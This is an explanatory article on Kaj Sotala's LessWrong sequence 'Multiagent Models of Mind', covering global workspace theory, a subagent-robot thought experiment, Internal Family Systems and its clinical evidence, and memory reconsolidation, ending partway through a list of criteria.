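# Kaj Sotala's "Multiagent Models of Mind"

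## What the sequence is and the ideas it starts from

"Multiagent Models of Mind" is a series of posts by Kaj Sotala on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. Sotala models the human mind as subsystems that have separate beliefs and goals and communicate partly through consciousness. Sotala draws on neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation manuals to explain why people procrastinate, how therapy changes them and how meditation affects the sense of being a self.

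Sotala is a Finnish writer and researcher who had earlier worked on the risks of advanced AI. In 2015, Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a survey of proposed safeguards. The Foundational Research Institute, a group concerned with preventing suffering on a very large scale, supported the series as part of Sotala's research there. The institute, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, still includes Sotala's *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind* (2019) in its research list, though the entry covers only the first six posts.

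Late in 2018 Sotala sketched some of the ideas in a comment on the blog Slate Star Codex, then reposted the comment on a personal blog. The repost, *Tentatively considering emotional stories (IFS and “getting into Self”)*, appeared on LessWrong on 30 November 2018. It describes what Sotala had gained from Internal Family Systems (IFS), Richard Schwartz's school of psychotherapy, which treats the mind as a set of "parts". It already contains the idea the series would build on, that a part of the mind puts a worry into consciousness so that the rest of the mind can weigh it in a decision. The series itself began on 7 January 2019. Ten more posts followed by early November of that year, and six on Buddhist insight meditation came out between 5 May and 5 June 2020, according to the dates on *Subagents*, LessWrong's listing of posts on the subject. Sotala later added five more, bringing the index,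 *Multiagent Models of Mind*, to 22 posts. The last, from December 2023, is about AI takeover.

### One agent, or many

Sotala starts by defining an agent as anything we can usefully describe as having beliefs and goals and as acting on its beliefs to reach its goals. Decision theorists make this exact with a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An ideal agent picks the action a with the largest sum of P(o|a) × U(o) over all outcomes o, where P(o|a) is the probability the agent gives to outcome o after action a, and U(o) is that outcome's utility. A learner can arrive at such behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a reward signal, and comes to favour the actions that have brought more reward.

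In *Sequence introduction*, Sotala calls the description of a person as one such agent a "leaky abstraction", a term from programming. An abstraction hides how a thing works so that people can think about something simpler. It leaks when the hidden workings produce behaviour that the simpler version fails to predict. For example, a program can treat a file on a distant server as if it were on the local disk, but when the network drops, the programmer has to know about networks.

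Sotala credits earlier LessWrong writing with the same thought, especially Scott Alexander's posts on a "blue-minimizing robot". Alexander's robot fires a laser wherever its camera picks up enough blue. An observer would say that it wants to rid the world of blue things. But if someone puts a colour-inverting lens over the camera, the robot shoots at yellow things and makes no attempt to remove the lens. It never had the goal of getting rid of blue things, even though that goal had explained its behaviour well until then. People are a less extreme case. Beliefs and goals explain their behaviour much of the time, but do so badly when someone wants to finish a thesis, knows that an afternoon's work would help, and spends the afternoon watching videos.

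On this basis, Sotala criticized the Sequences, the essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky on which LessWrong was built. Sotala thought their biggest flaw was blaming failures of rationality mostly on cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment), when learning about biases turns out not to make people substantially more effective. A writer who assumes that humans are goal-directed agents will naturally look for irrationality in the agent's reasoning, because the model has no other place for it.

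One reader was not convinced that the claim was true, or that it was an important criticism of the essays. Both doubts have some merit. Yudkowsky had warned in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* that clever people use their knowledge of biases as ammunition against whatever they dislike, so the founding essays did not treat such knowledge as a cure. Researchers who pooled 54 randomised experiments with almost 11,000 students also found that teaching people about biases can improve their decisions, although it takes much more than a chart of biases to avoid. These results count against the strong reading of Sotala's claim. They don't rule out a weaker reading, because a student who does better on a decision task after a course may be no better at getting a thesis written. The experiments also don't test Sotala's explanation of why the essays dwelt on biases.

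Sotala replaces the single agent with subagents, which are subsystems of the mind that one treats as having their own beliefs and goals. A subagent need not be a miniature person or plan ahead. The best-known forerunner is *The Society of Mind* (1986) by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who proposed that intelligence arises from many small processes, none of them intelligent alone. His running example is a child stacking blocks. A process called Builder sets off others that start the tower, add to it and stop. The process that adds blocks relies on simpler ones that find a block, grasp it and put it down. Similar models had also appeared on LessWrong. Wei Dai published a "master-slave" model of human preferences there in 2009, Alexander extended it to conflicts between mental subagents the following year, and Jan Kulveit wrote about multi-agent minds and AI alignment a few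 weeks before Sotala's series began.

Two readers objected to the word "agent". One said that a definition loose enough to include a thermostat loses whatever makes a human an agent. This rather misses the point, since Sotala asks only whether the description is useful. The other reader's objection is harder to answer. Any complex object can be called "multi-agent", so the theory is close to a tautology. Only its details keep it from being one, so Sotala has to specify which subsystems there are, how they exchange information, and when one can block another. He uses global workspace theory to explain how they exchange information.

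### The global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later worked out how a brain might implement it, in a version they called the global neuronal workspace. Sotala's second post is a long summary of Dehaene's book *Consciousness and the Brain* (2014).

In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without awareness, recognising faces, parsing words and preparing movements. Most of their results stay local. When attention amplifies a result past a threshold, a network of long-range connections between the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate regions of the cortex broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Dehaene calls this sudden, self-sustaining surge "ignition". The person becomes conscious of the broadcast result and can use it in speech, memory and deliberate action. *Consciousness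 in the Brain*, a review of theories from July 2026, still ranks the theory among the most influential models of consciousness.

Much of the evidence comes from masking, in which a second image follows the first so closely that people fail to see the first. In 2007 Antoine Del Cul, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds, then showed a mask of letters after a delay varied in small steps up to 100 milliseconds. Participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than five and rated how well they had seen it. They mostly missed the digit when the delay was shorter than about 50 milliseconds, and visibility rose steeply at longer delays. Electrodes on the scalp picked up early visual activity even for digits participants had not seen. Activity later than about 270 milliseconds, spread over frontal, parietal and temporal areas, rose steeply at the same delay as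 reported visibility. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) count this match between the masking threshold and the late brain response among the theory's strongest evidence that access to consciousness is abrupt rather than gradual.

A reader was puzzled that consciousness could be limited to one item at a time, since working memory holds several. Sotala answered that working memory may consist of separate stores attached to the workspace. Each store could hold an item briefly and play it back into consciousness before it fades, so a person would cycle quickly through a handful of items while being conscious of one at a time.

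This cycling matters for Sotala because it lets a parallel brain work step by step. In computer science, a "production system" is a set of if-then rules that share one memory. When a rule's condition matches what is in the memory, the rule fires and changes the memory, which may satisfy another rule's condition. With suitable rules and enough memory, such a system can carry out any computation. In Sotala's version, the memory is the content of consciousness, and the rules belong to subagents that compete to change it. In 2009, Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene found support for the step-by-step part, again with masked digits. People could add two to a digit they had not consciously seen, or compare it with five, more accurately than chance, but they could not do one and then the other.

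Other readers doubted that unconscious processes are quite so limited, since solutions to hard problems sometimes come to mind complete. Sotala replied with a passage from Dehaene's book in which conscious work starts an unconscious search, and with an experiment by the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis that Dehaene cites. Students chose among four cars after four minutes of either deliberation or distraction, and 60 percent of the distracted group picked the best car, compared with 22 percent of the deliberating group. The experiment is weak support, because a large replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues in 2015 found no advantage for distraction.

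### The adversarial test

The theory's neuronal version has since faced a much harder test. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues describe how its supporters and those of a rival, integrated information theory, agreed in advance on predictions and on what would count as failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with the degree to which a network's parts causally constrain one another, and places it mainly towards the back of the cortex. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The teams recorded 120 of them with functional MRI, 102 with magnetoencephalography (which measures the brain's magnetic fields) and 34, all epilepsy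 patients, through electrodes inside the skull.

Workspace theorists had predicted that the prefrontal cortex would represent what people see and would ignite briefly when an image appears and again when it vanishes. They also expected it to synchronise briefly with the visual areas that specialise in the kind of object on view.

The results on content were mixed. The teams could tell faces from objects about 70 percent of the time using the prefrontal electrodes, and more than 95 percent of the time using electrodes further back. They found no trace in the prefrontal cortex of *which* face or object a person was looking at. Information about the direction a face was turned showed up there only in the magnetic recordings, barely above chance, and may have leaked in from neighbouring regions. The teams did not find synchrony on the measure they had registered beforehand, but did find it on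 another they tried afterwards.

The prediction of a second ignition failed, as none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses. The same analysis detected that pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, and many prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image came on, so an insensitive method would not explain the missing responses in prefrontal areas. Integrated information theory did no better overall, because the sustained synchrony it required at the back of the cortex did not appear.

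Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner, and nothing since has settled the matter. Workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige argue that the test challenged a class of predictions that several theories share, so it challenged the theories without deciding between them. The collaboration had designed two experiments from the start, as its members explain in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, another team (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments to test both theories in non-human primates and mice.

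Most of Sotala's model does not depend on the prefrontal cortex. It needs many processes working in parallel, a narrow channel between them, and a way of chaining their outputs, and a workspace located elsewhere could have all of these. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that their test addresses the theory's proposed location in the brain and hardly tests its computational core, so a pass would not have confirmed that core either. The missing second ignition is harder to reconcile with the model. If subagents act by changing the contents of a shared workspace, then every change in what a person is conscious of should be an update to that workspace, and the participants presumably noticed when the picture disappeared. Either the update happened somewhere other than where Dehaene expected it, which would not affect Sotala's model, or conscious content can change without a broadcast, which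 would be a problem for it. Sotala had already told a reader that strictly equating the contents of consciousness with those of the workspace seemed too strong.

Sotala also applies the theory beyond what neuroscientists have tested. The series is largely about fear, shame and conflicting wishes, but when Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige audited a sample of experiments bearing on theories of consciousness, they found none with emotionally charged content under their standard criteria, and 6 of 57 under the loosest ones. They also note that workspace theorists justify the broadcast by the flexibility it gives, not as a way to settle disputes. Circuits in the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, can choose between competing actions without consciousness. The idea that subagents resolve their conflicts in the workspace is therefore Sotala's extension of the theory, and it needs its own evidence.

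### Reception

LessWrong's readers liked the series. The opening post scored 126, the post that builds an IFS-like model scored 297 and drew 86 comments, and the summary of *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, a book on how therapy changes beliefs, scored 341. The later meditation posts drew less interest, with the lowest scoring 63. The site's editors chose the summary of Dehaene's book as a curated post and praised Sotala for asking how well the underlying experiments would replicate.

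The results of the 2019 Review, in which 88 members voted on the lasting value of 116 posts from that year, were more uneven. Among the 61 voters with the longest record of well-received contributions, *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* came seventh, the IFS post came 61st, the introduction tied for 68th and the Dehaene summary tied for 79th. The votes reflect how useful the site's members found the posts, and most members had no special means of checking the neuroscience. One reviewer who did have graduate training in the field wrote that the Dehaene summary gave a non-mysterious answer to the question of consciousness that was new to them. Another thought the workspace gave substance to the old division between fast, intuitive "System 1" and slow, deliberate "System 2", but found the post long enough to split in two.

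Reviewers of the introduction liked the series as a whole more than that post. One doubted the post was worth reprinting because it is mainly an index. Another called the series some of the best psychology on LessWrong that year, and wanted any reprint of the IFS material to include comments by PJ Eby, who had argued about it with Sotala at length. A third admitted that much of their own evidence about how minds work is internal and hard to share. They had used Sotala's models a few times, but valued the series more for giving them the courage to build such models at all.

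Private evidence of this kind has a weakness, because someone who has just read that the mind consists of parts may well look inward and find parts. A commenter under *Sequence introduction* reported this happening. Inner agents had appeared and begun to argue over whether they represented real structures in the brain or were one imaginative part putting on a puppet show. The commenter wrote that they wanted a real-time brain scan.

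## How competing subagents produce behaviour

Sotala uses global workspace theory to explain how subagents can communicate, but the theory doesn't explain which subagents a mind would have or why they would work against each other. *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (Sotala, 2019) addresses these questions with a thought experiment about a robot, which shows how something like Internal Family Systems (IFS) could follow from ordinary machine learning. Sotala had twice read about IFS on Wikipedia and dismissed it as nonsense, and the thought experiment is meant for readers with the same reaction. Sotala offers it as a reason to think the IFS model could be true, not as an argument that it is.

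### Building the robot

The robot learns by reinforcement in the real world, where some mistakes could wreck it. It might also forget a narrow escape and repeat the mistake. Sotala's remedy comes from Zachary Lipton and colleagues, who in 2016 proposed permanently storing "danger states", the situations that came shortly before a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is a burnt finger, reaching for the stove is a danger state. The robot uses these stored states to train a fear model, which estimates how likely a new situation is to end badly, so that a burn from one stove makes it careful around others.

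Lipton and colleagues assumed that someone could label the catastrophes in advance. Sotala instead gives the robot sensors for damage and low battery. When the distress from these sensors passes a threshold, the robot stops everything else to escape and stores a memory of the situation and what led up to it. Afterwards it replays the memory in its workspace to train the fear model. From then on, the fear model sends fear into the workspace whenever the robot sees or imagines something similar.

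This works for stoves, but the fear comes too late against anything that moves around and hunts the robot. Sotala therefore gives each fear model a manager, which learns which actions would eventually set off the fear and blocks them beforehand. He borrows the idea from William Saunders and colleagues (2017), in whose design a human overseer blocks a learner's dangerous actions while a second program learns to predict which actions the overseer would block. For example, if the robot's enemies are protesters angry about losing their jobs to machines, the fear model learns to recognise their clothing and the manager learns to avoid their headquarters. Sotala admits that ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually learn the same behaviour, but managers speed it up.

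Firefighters take over once the fear has started, and try to get the robot out of the situation. A default planner proposes whatever it expects to bring the most reward, but it has only a few votes. A self-narrating subagent records the robot's actions as though a single agent had chosen them.

### The voting rule

At each time step the subagents submit items to the workspace, such as a feeling of fear or an intention to make breakfast. Subagents that submit the same item add their votes together, and a lottery picks the winner:

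P(item) = votes for that item / all votes cast

The motor system carries out an intention only if it stays in the workspace for several steps.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that "cook" has 3 votes, "leave the stove" has 6 and "poke it" has 1, and that an intention must win three draws in a row. Cooking has a 0.3 chance of winning each draw, so its chance of winning three in a row is 0.3³ = 0.027. If the fear weakens and "leave the stove" drops to 1 vote, cooking has 3 votes out of 5, and its chance rises to 0.6³ = 0.216. Cooking is now eight times as likely, though it has no more votes than before. Requiring three wins in a row also magnifies leads. When the fear was strong, leaving had twice as many votes as cooking but was eight times as likely to win three draws in a row.

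Subagents can form alliances under this rule without detecting each other. Suppose a manager with 2 votes has learned to prevent burns. If it votes for cooking while the fear is weak, the chance of "poke it" winning a draw falls from 1 in 5 to 1 in 7. Reinforcement will therefore teach the manager to support the planner, even though making breakfast is not its goal.

A manager can also support anything that happens to push an unwelcome intention out of the workspace. The robot then loses interest in the task or keeps forgetting it. The self-narrating subagent has access to the workspace but not to the votes, so it records that the robot is forgetful. Sotala thinks people overlook their own managers for the same reason. He may be right, but this makes the model harder to test, because a person with a well-hidden manager and a person with a bad memory would give the same report.

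A worse flaw in the design is that managers and firefighters learn from whether the fear subsides, which is a poor measure of whether the danger has gone. A manager may block any thought about the protesters, which leaves the robot unable to plan for them. A firefighter may settle on whatever activity is most absorbing. In Sotala's example, the robot flees the stove and ends up looking at pictures of beautiful naked robots. It then starts to fear that it will never get breakfast made, so it goes back to the stove, where the first fear returns.

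### From the robot to IFS

IFS has the same roles. An exile holds a painful memory, such as that of a romantic rejection. A manager keeps the person from asking anyone out, and if they ask anyway and are rejected, a firefighter makes them drink that evening. Sotala maps the exile to the robot's isolated memory and the fear it produces.

Sotala disagrees with Schwartz about why exiles exist. In Schwartz's account, parts split off to protect the rest of the mind from damage. This made no evolutionary sense to Sotala, since a frightening event is information and doesn't injure the brain. He thinks the mind keeps the memory apart so that the organism can't lose it. Even an ordinary childhood upset can be enough if the child felt unable to cope. A later post places such upsets on a continuum with severe trauma, with dissociative identity disorder at the far end. One reader had recommended studying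 subagents in people with that disorder because they are easy to see there.

Another post explains "System 2" reasoning as subagents using the workspace to work step by step. If so, people have no separate faculty of reason that could overrule a manager. The closest thing is the default planner, which has few votes.

### Akrasia as disagreement

Sotala explains akrasia, acting against one's own better judgment, as a disagreement among subagents. Someone who says "I know I should be working" is reporting the conclusion of some subagents. Others haven't accepted it, and the mind as a whole keeps to the old behaviour.

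Sotala gives the example of Eric, who learned as a child that refusing people is unsafe and developed a protector that makes him agree to everything. As an adult he takes on far too much, but saying no still feels dangerous, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When people ask anyway, a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised, and eventually people stop relying on him. Each protector deals with a problem that the one before it caused. Sotala thinks most people get by with a stack like this, though it leaves them with a few neuroses. It becomes a trap for people who are punished for almost any mistake, or whose surroundings have changed since the stack formed.

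Sotala draws on work by the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and others on the basal ganglia to explain the brain mechanism. Brain systems send the basal ganglia "bids" for or against an action, and a strong bid leads to the inhibition of competing bids until one system controls the muscles. Sotala applies this to the habit of checking a phone when bored, where the subagent is just a learned response to boredom. To replace it, a person first practises noticing the urge. A goal-directed system can then bid for something else, such as smiling and letting the mind wander, and if that turns out to feel better, its bids become stronger.

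In the basal ganglia, a strong bid suppresses the weak ones, whereas a weak item in the robot's lottery always keeps its proportional chance. Bids in the basal ganglia also don't have to become conscious first. The lottery is best treated as an illustration of how conflict might play out, since nobody has measured anything in the brain that corresponds to the votes.

Sotala names three conditions for changing a behaviour. The mind as a whole must find it likely enough that the new behaviour is better, no protector with a lot of weight can be convinced that it is bad, and the person needs enough slack in their life to try it. The third condition fits the common experience of falling back into old habits under stress. The first two are nearly circular, because the usual evidence that a subagent is still unconvinced is that the person hasn't changed.

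Scott Alexander's 2021 essay *Toward a Bayesian Theory of Willpower* gives a rival account. Here too, bids compete in the basal ganglia, but they come from three fixed sources: a standing bias towards doing nothing, a reinforcement learner that favours what has been rewarding, and conscious reasoning about what would be best. Alexander treats each bid as evidence for an action, and willpower as the weight that conscious reasoning gets. He suggests that dopamine carries this weight, which would explain why stimulant drugs make dull work easier.

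Alexander's account seems to fit someone who can't start anything, pleasant or not. Someone who answers every email except the one from their thesis supervisor seems to fit Sotala's better, because a general shortage of willpower would affect the other emails too. One reader of Sotala's akrasia post seemed to fit Alexander's account. Doing the right thing had never felt rewarding to them, and after four weeks on aripiprazole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors, they were starting to notice a benefit.

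### Are there really parts?

PJ Eby, who comments on LessWrong as pjeby, thought Sotala was wrong to talk about "parts". Eby argued that a good explanation breaks something complicated into simpler pieces, and that replacing one agent with several doesn't do that. Eby offered a short account that covers exiles, managers and firefighters without treating them as parts. In this account, some experiences are so painful that people won't risk having them again. The relief of keeping such an experience out of mind reinforces whatever achieved it, whether denial, distraction or a plan to become too perfect for anyone to reject.

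Sotala saw little difference between a part and an emotional schema, an unconscious, learned model of a problem and of how to avoid it. Eby thought the difference was huge because a schema is passive. It matches situations to predictions, and other machinery acts on those predictions. A therapist can simply change a schema, whereas an agent might have to agree to change itself. Eby compared people who look for a part's intentions to a programmer who can't find a bug because they keep thinking about what they meant the program to do. He also pointed out that a harsh inner voice often loses its power if the person imagines it saying the same words in a squeaky voice, even though an agent that wanted to criticise would have no reason to stop.

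Another commenter suggested that subpersonalities don't exist until someone asks about them, much as an improvising actor invents a character on the spot. Eby replied that a model without subagents should then get the same results with less trouble, and that in his experience it usually did. IFS depends on the opposite view. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Going On In IFS?*, Alexander describes a session in which a client might find that the part sabotaging their relationship is a snake called Sabby. The client is supposed to discover the snake and learn what it will agree to, without making any of it up.

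Sotala answered that the robot contains only learning systems, not little people. These systems send things into the workspace and adjust to the results. As with the thermostat, he thought the only question was whether it is useful to call them agents. He compared the mind to a parliament, which makes decisions as a whole, but anyone who wants to predict its votes needs to know about its members and their deals. Sotala granted, though, that many of his examples would work just as well with one agent that holds conflicting beliefs.

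This dispute is only partly about words. Eby believes that the brain has a limited set of general capacities, such as punishing and protesting, which experience attaches to particular triggers. He compares them to muscles, in that a person can learn to leave one unused in a given situation but can't change what it does. In IFS, by contrast, a protector can give up its old role and take on a healthier one. These are different predictions about what happens after therapy, and the only evidence offered in the discussion was personal experience.

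The argument grew so long that Sotala wrote a separate reply, which LessWrong's *Internal Family Systems* page dates to 29 October 2019. In the comments on that reply, he defended IFS as the most versatile method he had tried. A few days later he wondered whether he had instead been working directly on memories all along, since his own parts had never been much like people.

Sotala (2022) gives a more settled answer in *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"*. He describes parts as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times. They are "more than just metaphorical" but not complete minds, though a person can work with them *as if* they were. His example is an IFS case study of a client with a "confuser" part, which muddles the client whenever an unpleasant subject comes up. In Sotala's explanation, the client at some point felt uncomfortable,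 happened to become confused, and felt better. A learning system registered the relief and began to trigger the confusion again in similar situations. He doesn't think anything in the client's brain is trying to confuse them.

That is very nearly Eby's explanation. Sotala keeps the practical claim that the method works better when people treat a part as a person. He suspects this is because the brain stores a partial snapshot of its state when it first learns such a trick. If the client was six at the time, the snapshot may include other feelings and ways of thinking from that age, so in a sense the therapist really would be talking to a six-year-old. He labels this as his own interpretation. A year later, he told a reader that he had more details but still agreed with the general picture.

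### The clinical evidence for IFS

In 2019 Sotala warned that IFS had "conspicuously little" peer-reviewed support apart from a few pilot studies. It has still spread quickly, with more than 12,000 clinicians trained by 2022, according to *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention* (Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues, 2025). The studies are much smaller than one might expect from that number.

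| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haddock and colleagues, 2017 | 37 female college students with depression | Cognitive behavioural therapy | Both groups improved, with no significant difference |
| First pilot of the PARTS programme | 15 people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | None reported | Symptoms fell, with an effect size of 0.7 at 16 weeks and 0.9 at 24 |
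| Ally and colleagues, 2025 | 10 people with PTSD and a substance use disorder | None | Symptoms fell by 1.7 points a week on an 80-point scale; 7 finished |
| Ally and colleagues, 2026 | 30 people with PTSD | None | Symptoms fell by 0.63 standard deviations; 24 finished |

The 2017 trial is the only one in the table that compares IFS with another treatment. In *Internal family systems*, Matuschak quotes its finding that the two groups did not differ significantly in how much or how fast they improved. This doesn't show that the treatments are equally good, because a trial of 37 people split evenly can reliably detect only a difference of nearly one standard deviation or more, which would be very large for two established talking therapies.

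The other three studies tested versions of PARTS, an online programme that combines group and individual IFS sessions. The latest, *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress* (Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues, November 2026), followed patients at a community clinic through 16 weeks of treatment. Symptoms fell by 0.63 standard deviations, or about nine points on the symptom checklist. The 2025 pilot had used 9 to 12 points as the range for real improvement. Symptoms tended to fall more in patients whose self-compassion rose more and who became better at stepping back from their thoughts. But the patients rated themselves, the final survey came only two weeks after the last group session, and there was no control group to show how many would have improved anyway. Joss and colleagues published a randomised trial of PARTS in 2026. Ally and colleagues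 cite it alongside the pilots, and describe the effects on symptoms as large but the evidence of efficacy as preliminary.

Buys concluded in a 2025 review that Internal Family Systems (IFS) therapy looks promising, with strong qualitative and emerging quantitative evidence, according to Wikipedia's *Internal Family Systems Model*. Alexander is more jaded in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *The Others Within Us*, a book on IFS. He writes that there is always some exciting new therapy that does brilliantly in its first few small studies, and that IFS is the latest.

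Other critics worry about harm. Clinicians writing in the Society for Psychotherapy's *Internal Family Systems Exploring Its Problematic Popularity* believe that the use of IFS "has moved beyond its evidence base". They are most concerned about people with psychosis. Existing studies left these people out, but in the clinicians' experience, some therapists may be treating them with IFS anyway. DB Recovery Resources' *Internal Family Systems therapy* (2026) reports that the journalist Sigal Samuel and the psychiatrist Carl Erik Fisher discussed in Vox how IFS might harm clients "epistemically", that is, in their grasp of what is true. McAllen (2025) describes a mild example in *Trauma's New Look*. When she told Schwartz in an interview that she was sceptical of IFS, he asked her to focus on the scepticism, and the interview turned into a therapy session. If proponents of IFS can treat doubts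 about it as material for therapy, they will seldom have to answer objections.

Even if large trials eventually show that IFS works well, they would provide little evidence about whether minds have parts, and Sotala agreed with Eby that these are separate questions. Several elements of an IFS session could help on their own. Ally and colleagues describe one of its two phases as imaginal exposure to traumatic memories at a pace the client controls, and exposure is a standard trauma treatment that doesn't require a theory of parts. The client also practises self-compassion and gets the attention of a sympathetic therapist. The link between self-compassion and recovery in the 2026 study isn't specific to IFS either, because the researchers used questionnaires designed for mindfulness treatments. In a more informative trial, two groups would get the same exposure, compassion exercises and hours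 with a therapist, but only one group would talk to their parts.

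## How beliefs change: memory reconsolidation and meditation

If people procrastinate because their subagents disagree, they need some way of getting the subagents to agree. Sotala calls anything that resolves such a conflict "integration", whether the conflict is described as one between subagents or between beliefs. He thinks people do this all the time without noticing. Talking a problem through often helps even if the listener says nothing, because the speaker has to put each side of the dilemma into words.

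### Why contradictions persist

A brain could never finish checking every belief against every other. Sotala suggests that it compares beliefs only when they are active together and it notices a clash, so two contradictory beliefs can coexist for decades if they never come to mind at the same time. One reader objected that integrating beliefs can do harm, since rules that work in one area of life shouldn't spread to all the others. Sotala replied that using different rules for computer code and for people doesn't feel like a contradiction, and that rules conflict only when both apply to the same situation and one calls for an action the other forbids.

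Sometimes the mind also seems to resist an update. Suppose someone believes they have a good reason not to abandon a friend. A subagent that values the friendship may keep them from re-examining that belief, in case it turns out to be false. An IFS therapist might reassure the subagent that learning the truth wouldn't force them to abandon the friend. Sotala points out that this reassurance may be wrong, because if other subagents already want to drop the friend, the belief may be the only thing stopping them. He also describes this kind of resistance without referring to subagents. Most people would refuse to find out how good heroin feels, even though they would learn something true, because the experience might change what they want.

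Sotala takes an example of successful integration from a book on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which treats distress by examining the thoughts behind it. A depressed man called Walter judged himself harshly, and his therapist asked whether he would say the same to a friend in his position. Walter said no, but felt no better. A role-play in which he had to argue a depressed friend out of the same judgment did help. In Sotala's interpretation, the question only pointed out the contradiction, while the role-play made Walter take the kinder view as his own for a while, and it then replaced the harsh one. The harsh view could have prevailed instead if Walter had found a reason why his case really was different.

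### Richard's fear of speaking up

In *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, Ecker, Ticic and Hulley turn this pattern into a general theory of therapy. They think intense experiences leave behind emotional schemas, which produce feelings without explaining them and which new evidence normally doesn't reach.

Sotala's summary follows the case of Richard, a man in his thirties whose colleagues admired him but who couldn't bring himself to speak in meetings. Whenever he had something to say, he began to doubt that he knew what he was talking about. His therapist asked him to imagine making useful comments and feeling confident about them. This made Richard feel like his father, an assertive and obnoxious man whom people hated. His schema was roughly that anyone who speaks with confidence is obnoxious and will be hated for it. The self-doubt was unpleasant, but it protected him from being hated, which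 seemed worse.

The therapist didn't argue with any of this. She wrote the schema on a card in emotional language and asked Richard to read it every day and notice how true it felt. Ecker and colleagues think arguing at this stage pushes a schema out of awareness before it can change.

Two weeks later Richard mentioned a meeting in which he had thought of a solution and kept quiet. Someone else had then confidently suggested the same thing, and the others had looked pleased. The therapist had Richard relive the moment he held back, including his certainty that confidence would make people hate him, and then relive seeing the pleased faces. They went over the two experiences together several times, and he took home a second card that combined them. At a later session the therapist tried to provoke the old fear. Richard looked at her in silence for a few seconds, then said it seemed strange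 that it had ever troubled him.

On this theory, Richard loses only the generalisation. He still remembers his father and how people felt about him.

One reader asked how anyone could hold two beliefs in mind at once if consciousness has room for only one item. Sotala answered that in some of the book's transcripts the beliefs seem to alternate, and that this probably doesn't matter as long as the person feels the "oh" of noticing the conflict. If they never feel it, they may have identified the wrong schema. Collecting evidence of past successes to disprove "I always fail" won't help if the schema is really "I must never succeed, because jealous people hurt those who do". This advice is sensible, but it also lets a therapist blame any failure on not having found the right schema yet.

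Richard's self-doubt acts as a protector in IFS, and Sotala concluded that in many cases subagents probably just are schemas. This brought him closer to PJ Eby, who had wanted to drop talk of parts. Eby commented that when an old habit comes back after therapy, a second belief is maintaining it, rather than a part objecting to the change. In his example, Joe can't promote his work because his mother punished him for bragging. If therapy removes only the belief that bragging leads to disaster, Joe starts promoting himself but feels oddly bad about it and soon stops. He had also learned that people who go unpunished for bragging become obnoxious, so he still punishes himself.

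Scott Alexander had tried IFS and got no answer from his feelings, but he found schemas much easier to accept. In an essay on "mental mountains", he compared them to valleys separated by high mountains. In this picture, consciousness is a distant capital whose messengers can carry only short letters, and the therapist builds a road. Alexander thought the mountains exist because generalising is hard. The same barriers that kept the evidence from reaching Richard's fear let Alexander drop nearly all his Japanese manners without trying when he returned from several years in Japan. He also noticed that the picture resembles a theory by Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston, in which psychedelic drugs briefly flatten the mountains by weakening high-level beliefs.

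Alexander took the cures less seriously, joking that Richard's coworkers all applauded and became psychotherapists that very day. His skepticism is reasonable, since therapists who write a book about their method can choose which cases to include. Another reader had angrily stopped reading the book because a patient had another panic attack after the treatment that supposedly cured her. Sotala read the passage as describing one last attack, but the reader went back to it and found no stated follow-up period.

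### Does reconsolidation exist?

Ecker and colleagues attribute Richard's recovery to memory reconsolidation, in which recalling a memory opens it to change before the brain stores it again. They believe new learning can then erase the old emotional learning instead of suppressing it. Their explanation depends on three claims that each need their own evidence: that reconsolidation exists, that talking can trigger it, and that it is the reason therapies work.

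The best-known evidence for reconsolidation comes from rats. In *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval* (2000), Nader, Schafe and LeDoux trained rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. A day later they played the tone alone to bring back the fear memory. They immediately infused anisomycin, which blocks the production of new proteins, into the amygdala, a region critical for fear memory. When they tested the rats the next day, the fear had largely gone. Rats that received the drug without hearing the tone stayed afraid, and so did rats that received it six hours after the tone. The drug also worked when the researchers waited until 14 days after training to replay the tone. A single reminder thus seemed to make a memory that had already stabilized unstable again for a few hours.

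Other laboratories have since found similar effects in animals from crabs to fish. But *The standard reconsolidation protocol for auditory fear-conditioning does not account for fear to the test context*, a critique from 2023, argues that the original design has a weakness. Researchers usually play the reminder and run the final test in the same place, so the drug may have stopped the rats from forming a new fear of that place without affecting the old memory. The critique doesn't apply to experiments on fear of a place itself, which also support reconsolidation, so the case in animals remains fairly strong.

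Researchers can't put anisomycin into a person's amygdala, so they have to infer reconsolidation from behaviour. Elsey, Van Ast and Kindt (2018), in *Human memory reconsolidation*, set out four criteria for doing so:

- The treatment works only in combination with recall, and the effect is more than the sum of what each does alone.
- It fails if it comes too late, which in rats means about six hours after recall.
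- It changes the recalled memory and leaves others intact.
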